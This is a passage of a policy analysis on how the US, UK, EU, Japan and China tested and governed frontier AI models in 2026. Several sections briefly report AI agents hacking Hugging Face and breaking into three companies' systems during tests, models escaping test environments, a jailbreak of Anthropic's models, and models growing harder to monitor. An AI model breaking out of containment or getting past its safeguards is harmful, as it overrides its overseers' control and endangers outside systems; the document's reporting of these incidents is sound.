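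The business secretary fears that companies would keep their best models out of Britain. Mythos 5.1 shows that a developer can do without British customers for a while, but also that Britain can miss out on a model without having passed any law. Companies would lose revenue by staying away, and would probably do it only if testing were slow or unpredictable. Parliament could reduce the incentive to stay away by setting a short deadline for the tests and letting AISI run them while the company finishes its own checks.

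AISI could still test open models without special access. It found that two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Narayan told Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.6 times as long as the open models could. Most of the latest models have beaten that trend. AISI could follow the general direction of progress this way, but could not warn anyone about a particular closed model before its release.

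Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as developing Inspect into a standard tool for the industry and researching ways to trace what AI agents do. This would leave AISI less exposed to another dispute with Washington. But it would also take up the time of the specialists who test unreleased models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them.

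## Turning test results into government decisions

When government testers find a serious flaw in a model, the developer often fixes it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. But if the developer refuses, or officials doubt that the fix works, the government has to decide whether to delay the model, restrict it or let it go ahead. Neither AISI nor CAISI has the power to make that decision.

Several agencies will usually have an opinion on a new model. Suppose a cyber agency finds that it can break into hospital networks, a weapons laboratory finds little biological risk, and the trade department warns that a delay would help foreign rivals. A coordinating office exists to turn these views into one decision. Each agency sends in its findings by a set date, the office weighs them, and the head of government or a named official decides. An agency with the necessary legal power then acts, and the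 company gets one answer from one person. Without such an office, the company might get three answers, or seek out the official most likely to give the answer it wants.

The United States had to make several such decisions in 2026, and for most of the year it had no settled way of making them.

### The order of 2 June

Officials first disagreed about the procedure. In mid-May, Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) quoted an industry source who wanted to know how to handle the next powerful model without the government inventing a new process each time. Later that month, the White House called off a signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly said that people in the industry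 worried a voluntary review could become a licensing system and help China catch up.

Trump signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order reduced this to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico's description of the cut as a victory for the industry. The cut may have made little difference to the testers, since 30 days is still far longer than the 96 hours AISI later had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

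The division of work was a bigger problem. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the job of designing the review jointly to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and defends military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian ones. These three must consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The NSA director uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are powerful enough for the review to cover.

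CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers, but the order does not mention CAISI. It is involved only through the director of its parent agency, NIST, whom the three lead agencies must consult. One of those three, CISA, was poorly equipped to take on new work. The Brennan Center noted that CISA had lost a third of its workforce and almost every senior career official under Trump.

The order also did not name anyone to decide what to do after a bad test result. This mattered ten days later, when the government wanted to take a model away. The omission might not matter much in a purely voluntary scheme, because the developer would decide.

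### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. Some officials complained that the new order gave other agencies work that CAISI was already doing.

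One argument for some secrecy is that a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help people who want to use it that way. But CAISI could have left out the dangerous details, as AISI does.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), released by his office, gives the full text. Budd supported the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. This is his best argument, because DeepSeek's models are open, so keeping quiet about their flaws protects very little.

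If CAISI publishes nothing, the government's decisions are also harder to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials followed the findings, ignored them or never read them.

### Taking Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Trump's instructions to warn him that a letter was coming. The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and barred every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that when Amodei called back to say the letter would have this effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

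The trouble had started with a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a business partner. Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government had not explained its concern in the letter. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but outside cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, removing two models did little to stop attackers, who could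 have switched to a competitor's.

It is unclear how much CAISI's tests influenced the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to Transformer, the decision instead came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, although CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do.

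Both accounts could be true, because officials can commission a test and then decide for other reasons. CAISI's report would probably settle the question if it showed how serious the testers considered the flaw, but CAISI could no longer publish its reports.

CAISI had more influence over the models' return. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. According to an anonymous US official who spoke to Axios, the only source for this exchange, CAISI and the NSA told them that the changes were not good enough, and Anthropic made more. If that is right, the exchange led to a stronger safeguard, and it is how a coordinating office would use its testers.

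Access came back in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Policy Press explained that the letter exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Various agency heads gradually approved Anthropic's changes. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to conditions that, according to DW, included looking for security risks and addressing them. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

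As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of every 100 warnings like Amazon's concern a serious flaw. A government that blocks a model after every warning makes 80 mistaken blocks. If it first runs a test that confirms 90% of the serious flaws and wrongly confirms 10% of the others, it makes 18 correct blocks and 8 mistaken ones, and misses 2 serious flaws. However, the model stays available during testing. If attackers could do great damage in those few days, it is reasonable to block first and test afterwards, and the administration's defenders could describe its actions in June roughly this way. But the government would then need to finish its tests quickly, and Anthropic's customers waited 19 days.

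### An export rule used as a recall

The legal basis for the directive was shaky. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but that nobody had seen one this broad.

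Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes two legal difficulties with the letter. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but covered foreigners of every nationality. It also treated use of the models as an export. Fable 5's users receive answers to their questions but not the model's weights or code, and the department has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could respond that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, but the essay still considers the legal theory novel and uncertain. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

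Kessler also testified that other agencies had not reviewed the directive. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the law does not require their approval for an "is informed" letter. The government therefore made its most forceful AI decision of 2026 without the formal coordination it uses for much smaller ones.

### The request to OpenAI

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from the offices of Cairncross and the science adviser. Lutnick also discussed the model with Sam Altman to make sure that every relevant part of the government had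 tested and approved it.

This was a better way to intervene than the Anthropic letter. No customers depended on GPT-5.6 yet, and OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials. The stated reason was the model's ability, which Axios' source compared to Mythos's, so the government did not have to prove that a particular jailbreak was serious. According to Transformer, CAISI again played only a minor part in both the delay and the approval.

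OpenAI agreed to the request, though Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that by 10 July the company had announced a wide release and Altman was calling the process "very productive" on television. He had good reason to be polite, since the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its best products. Kessler soon told Congress that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if other companies did not follow the voluntary route. Sacks had warned in May that voluntary review might turn into something like licensing, and by July it partly had.

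### Who was in charge?

A company would have had trouble finding out who could clear its model. In Anthropic's case, Treasury Secretary Bessent received the first warning, and the Commerce secretary sent the letter. CAISI and the NSA judged the repairs. The offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser joined the technical talks, as did the Treasury's chief information officer. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. In OpenAI's case, two White House offices made the request, but the Commerce secretary also wanted to be satisfied.

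OpenAI also could not learn much from Anthropic's experience, because it could not see that company's talks with the government. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between two of the officials, Cairncross and Bessent. It described Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, as continuing the work of Sacks and another departing adviser. MLex reported that the civilian and intelligence agencies appeared to lack coordination.

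Companies and investors complained more about the lack of rules than about the restrictions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that building was hard "when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, said there was "far too much confusion" about the vetting process.

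The framework that the June order called for might have cleared this up. It was due at the start of August, and on 4 August officials showed a draft to several large technology companies. But Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Even people at AI companies were unsure which types of models it covered, according to a CNN story carried by KQ2.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the rules with only the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and could lead to regulatory capture. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework for security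 reasons.

One practical advantage of secrecy is that developers cannot train a model to pass a test they have never seen. But the government could keep the test secret and still publish the rule for who has to take it. Tech Policy Press proposed combining classified red-teaming with a public threshold based on computing power or a model's abilities. Publishing the threshold would reveal little to an attacker, and small developers would know whether the review applied to them.

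### The accord and the task force

By September the administration was relying on promises from companies. On the 29th, Trump signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some of the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

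Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described the commitments as voluntary, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). The White House announced no way of enforcing them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should trust companies so much to police themselves when models had already been involved in hacking incidents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the accord as a start, and its text allows that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

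One important weakness of an accord like this, compared with a coordinating office, is that officials might never see the auditors' findings, which go to a committee of each company's own board.

Trump had also promised to name an AI "czar" within days. On 4 October he instead announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It is officially called the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred term for AI. International Business Times UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026) reported that the task force's powers were unclear and that officials had 60 days to propose a legal definition. The choice of Ferguson was a surprise because, on the day of the accord, Trump had listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch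 people misusing AI, but not the FTC.

The task force has the right people to coordinate. According to Ruberry, its members include the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and the NSA, which sets the threshold for review, is part of the Defense Department. By December, Stan was describing Clayton as the sole chair, with Ferguson as one of three vice chairs. If that arrangement holds, companies now have one person to contact.

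The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's proper responsibilities. Sacks, who helped delay the June order with a phone call, belongs to both the task force and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which is assessing the risks for the task force. He therefore has a say in both the scientific assessment and the recommendations based on it. He may well be open to persuasion, but anyone who wants an independent account of the risks would prefer the assessors and the policymakers to be different people.

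On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face in July.

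The task force will know which companies kept to these dates before its own report is due in mid-February, which will help it judge whether promises are enough. But the auditors have no deadline, so the task force will probably have to make its recommendations before it knows what they found.

### What is binding

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Who decided | CAISI's part | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
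| 2 June | Early-access order | Trump | Consulted through its parent agency | On federal agencies, but not on companies |
| Early June | Pause on CAISI's public reports | White House officials, including Cairncross | Had to stop publishing | On CAISI |
| 12 June | Export directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Trump, through Lutnick | Tested the model, with disputed influence | Yes, on Anthropic |
| Late June | Limits on GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices, with Lutnick involved | Minor | No |
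| 30 June | End of the export controls | Lutnick, after agency heads approved | Rejected the first fixes, with the NSA | Ended the licence requirement |
| 29 September | Accord | Trump and six companies | None reported | No |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | Task force and the same companies | None reported | No |

Only the export directive legally compelled a developer to do anything, and it lasted 18 days. The June order had specifically ruled out using its own review scheme to create a licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one under a different law.

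The accord might have some indirect legal force. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy promises. A developer that advertised an independent audit but never hired an auditor could face a similar case, and the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force. A company that hired an auditor and ignored the findings would be much harder to pursue, because the accord does not clearly commit companies to more than hiring one.

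### Fast decisions and fair ones

The best argument for deciding at the centre is that it worked quickly. A safety institute that found a dangerous jailbreak on a Friday could only ask the developer to act, whereas Lutnick used a letter to get two of the world's most capable models offline the same evening. The threat of another letter probably also made OpenAI more cooperative, and a government with that leverage does not have to use it often. Senior officials can also consider things that testers know little about, such as Bessent's fear of what Mythos could do to banks.

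But nobody outside the government could see why it acted. Its decisions also changed quickly, as they did in the autumn over AISI's access to new models. Developers could not plan around this or appeal to a standard they had not seen.

The process was also open to lobbying both for and against restrictions. Sacks's call delayed a safety order, whereas Amazon's warning helped bring about a restriction that outside experts thought excessive. Neither had to go through a formal procedure, because knowing the right official was enough. Smaller companies, academics and the public seldom have direct access to a Treasury secretary. An institute's finding at least comes with a method that other experts can criticise, if the government lets the institute publish it.

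These failures are mostly evidence for having a proper coordinating office. In June the United States had many powerful officials close to the president but no named decision-maker, no deadline and no duty to give reasons. The speed came from the Commerce Department's export powers and Trump's backing, and a coordinating office could have kept both. It could also have required a written finding from CAISI or the NSA before a block, or within a few days after an urgent one. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and set out in law.

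An office alone would not guarantee any of this, because a president can ignore a procedure he created. The task force has not yet had to decide whether to stop a model, so it is too early to know whether Trump would wait for its advice.

### Japan's headquarters

Japan's coordinating office, the AI Strategy Headquarters, was created by the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025. The prime minister heads it, and every other cabinet minister is a member. It drafts a national plan, which the cabinet first adopted in December 2025, and can ask ministries and other public bodies for information. Because the headquarters is set up by statute, companies can look up who sits on it and what it does, and a new prime minister cannot abolish it without parliament.

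The headquarters has much weaker powers than those the Americans used in June. The act requires companies to cooperate with the government's policies, and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, but it sets no fines and gives the headquarters no power to withdraw a model. The headquarters has also had less to decide, which is partly why it is orderly. Japan has no developer at the level of Anthropic or OpenAI, so its ministers have not faced a choice like Lutnick's.

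## Regulators with binding powers over AI models

In June 2026 the US government had to stretch an export rule to take two of Anthropic's models offline, because no federal law gave it power over frontier models. The European Union has such a law, the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand a developer's documents, test its model, order changes and impose fines. The Commission has been able to use these powers on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. China also has binding rules, but its regulator checks public AI services before they launch.

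### A unit inside the Commission

The AI Act gives binding powers over AI models to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the AI Office uses them on the Commission's behalf. The Commission set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024, according to *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024). The Office sits inside the Commission's department for digital policy and has no legal independence, so the commissioners, who are politicians, are ultimately responsible for any fine. The Office also has the task of promoting AI, according to the Commission's description of it.

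Novelli and colleagues compared putting EU enforcement inside a Commission department, giving it to an arm's-length agency, and combining the two, and they preferred the combination. The Commission chose a department, which gives it the most control and was probably also the quickest option, since a separate agency would have needed its own legislation.

The drawback is that trade policy can influence a decision about one company. Less independence may also mean less enforcement, as with the EU's competition authorities. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. But the Commission does sometimes punish American companies despite pressure. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as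 autonomous AI tests regulators*, it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different digital law, amid growing criticism from the Trump administration.

Another part of the Commission supervises ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law covers how people use the product, while the AI Act covers the underlying model. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments, according to Uuk. Putting both teams in one institution evidently did not guarantee that they would work together.

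### From a question to a fine

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models above the Act's threshold for systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can contest the "systemic risk" label, and Novelli and colleagues warn that rich companies could use such challenges to delay the stricter duties.

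The Commission's first formal step is a request for information under Article 91, which can cover the documents the Act already requires or anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

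If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It first has to consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. It may use its own staff or outside experts, and it can demand access to the model through the developer's servers or, if necessary, to the source code. AISI and CAISI lack this right of access. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an evaluation by warning the Office about a model.

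Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before ordering anything, it may open talks with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding.

Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company can be fined for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring an order. It has a right to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

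| Step | Article | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | From 24 August |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | None announced |
| Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | None announced |
| Fine the developer | 101 | None announced |

The 3% maximum applies to any company with an annual turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million, or about eleven days of sales. A developer with close competitors might lose more than that by holding back an important model for two months, so the fine alone may not persuade it to wait. The power to withdraw a model is a bigger threat, because it puts all of the model's European sales at risk.

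### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission already had two incidents to look into when the powers took effect. OpenAI had disclosed in late July that its models had hacked Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both developers by 31 July.

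JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that both companies had informed EU officials about their incidents. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) on the Chinese business news site Yicai. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the officials at about the time it published the post.

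The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers did not get these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

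The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier, informal questions. Copyright has little to do with dangerous capabilities, so part of the Office's early work would not count as safety under most definitions.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

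By 12 October the EU AI Office was demanding answers about risk from OpenAI and Anthropic (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). It had decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a fuller list of the Commission's questions: how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, a problem that AISI measured in December.

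Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

After four months the Office was therefore still on the first of its four steps. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, had said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission can reply that it would need evidence to defend a fine in court, and that the American directive of June showed what happens when a government acts first and explains later. That is a good reason to collect evidence before fining anyone, but a weaker reason not to test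 the models, because evaluating them is a way to collect evidence.

### Do the rules cover an accident during testing?

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the incidents as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. In October, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers were disputing the Act's scope.

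The Commission could argue, as Bloomberg's sources did according to Stanciuc, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. OpenAI's case may be easier for the Commission than it first appears. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two models that broke out was Sol, the company's flagship. By 10 July, OpenAI had announced the wide release of GPT-5.6, the model family that includes Sol. If the break-in came after Sol went on sale in Europe, an exemption for work done before release would be hard to apply.

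There is a good argument for keeping the exemption, even though it protects developers. Someone has to test whether models can break into computers, and AISI's accident in July shows that careful testers can make mistakes. If the Commission could fine a company for every accident, companies might run fewer of these tests. But a developer that contained a powerful agent poorly could do as much harm before release as after. A narrower rule could allow dangerous tests and still require proper containment, monitoring and quick reporting to anyone affected. Legislators would have to write that rule if the Court of Justice accepted the companies' reading.

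### Staff, vacancies and money

Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan counted 36 staff in the unit just before enforcement began, but the difference may come from vacancies or a different counting date. By comparison, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and does not have to prosecute companies.

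A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Together, the two units have 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but the 160 may not cover exactly the same jobs.

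The Office has had trouble filling its posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it had more than 125 staff in 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Without departures, those hires would have brought it to about 160 people, around 20 more than the figure Virkkunen gave in 2026. The Office did recruit 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and it attracted the Oxford researcher Jan Brauner to the safety unit. Because the Office is part of a Commission department, it also depends on the Commission for its posts and money.

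The AI Office's scientific support arrived late. In July 2026 the Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would be the Office's lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Scientific Panel first met in person on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), nearly four months after the enforcement powers took effect.

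The Office's small staff limits its power to evaluate models more than its power to make requests. A few lawyers can send a request to 30 companies in an afternoon. The Office would need something like AISI's cyber range, which took five months to build, to evaluate one frontier model properly. It can hire outside experts, but according to Lawfare, very few independent evaluators are qualified to do this work. This may help explain why the Office has made many requests but announced no evaluations.

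### What the 2026 amendments changed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed to simplify the rules. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, biometrics and migration, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the rules now start on 2 August 2028. The amendments did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

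They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The Omnibus therefore weakened mainly the parts of the Act that national authorities will enforce, and hardly weakened the rules for frontier models.

The AI Office enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules when the same company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also covers AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover other companies' products. If a software firm built a hospital tool on another company's model, a national authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model. If the tool failed because of a flaw in the model, the two would have to work together. *Building a centralised national AI authority* (Króliński, 2026)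 found no clear guidance on how they should run a joint investigation.

### Spain, Poland and the other member states

Each member state has had to make a choice like the Commission's. By early 2026, nine had formally designated their authorities, ten had proposals and eight had announced nothing, according to Króliński. 高 reported that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

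Of the 19 states that had named or proposed authorities, 17 divided market surveillance among more than one body, from two in Germany to 14 in France. Most of these bodies were existing regulators. The other two states, Lithuania and Poland, chose a single authority, which in Lithuania is the communications regulator. Hungary, which had looked like the clearest case of a single authority in 2025, now has two.

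Spain acted first, creating the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency (AESIA) in 2023, before the AI Act was law, as an autonomous agency under the digital ministry. But it then proposed dividing enforcement powers among seven bodies, including the data protection agency and the central bank. A new agency does not have to take over existing regulators' work, and Spain may gain a pool of AI specialists while keeping the central bank's knowledge of banks.

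Ireland chose a similar arrangement. In September 2025 it designated 13 existing bodies and announced a National AI Office, due by August 2026, to coordinate them. The office would have no market surveillance powers but would supply technical expertise to the bodies that have them. This deals with the shortage of experts more directly than creating another enforcer would.

Poland went furthest towards a single body. Its draft law would create the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI in Polish) as the country's only market surveillance authority. The commission would be the only entirely new institution in the EU with that role.

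The digital ministry originally wanted a fully independent agency. The finance ministry objected to the cost, and the government scaled the plan back. Under the compromise, KRiBSI would keep its legal powers, but the digital ministry would provide its operational support. Króliński doubts whether the legal safeguards for its independence will be enough in practice. His doubt is reasonable, because a minister who cannot tell the commission how to decide a case could still leave it short of investigators.

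Drawing on research into financial supervision, Króliński finds that a single authority can bring scarce AI specialists together but may know too little about the hospitals, schools and banks that use the technology. The draft law tries to fill this gap with a Social Council for AI, through which outside experts would advise the commission. Companies could also ask for a binding opinion on how the law applies to their products. This would give smaller firms certainty, but a commission with too few experts could issue a mistaken opinion and be bound by it.

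Novelli and colleagues had foreseen much of this trade-off. They thought that using an existing regulator in Germany, or placing a centre of AI experts inside one, would be more robust than creating a new agency. The experts would work alongside people who already understood the industry.

None of these designs has much of a record yet. Króliński studied a Polish draft from February 2026, before parliament had considered it, and the Omnibus has postponed most of the cases that national authorities were supposed to handle. But the Polish compromise already shows that a finance ministry can reduce a regulator's independence by refusing to pay for a separate staff, even if it does not oppose independence.

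### China's registration system

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which also controls online content and serves as the office of a Communist Party commission. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider has to pass a security assessment and register if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice includes most public chatbots.

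The provider first tests its own system. It then sends the administration's provincial office an application that includes its safety report, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national administration, which makes the final decision and publishes the names of approved services. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A company that only builds an app on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

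A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that the provider should test for. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all of them. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from making a chatbot that refuses everything.

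Political risks are a minority of the 31 listed in the written standard. Eight risks fall under violations of "core socialist values", and these include pornography, violence and terrorism as well as subversion and separatism. Nine concern discrimination, and the remaining 14 cover commercial wrongs, personal rights and unreliable answers. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others, which comes to at least 400 questions on socialist values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else.

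The officials' own tests appear to be more political. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that many of the questions in these tests concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. Companies prepare for the test they expect to face, so political control probably has more influence on Chinese chatbots than the standard alone would suggest.

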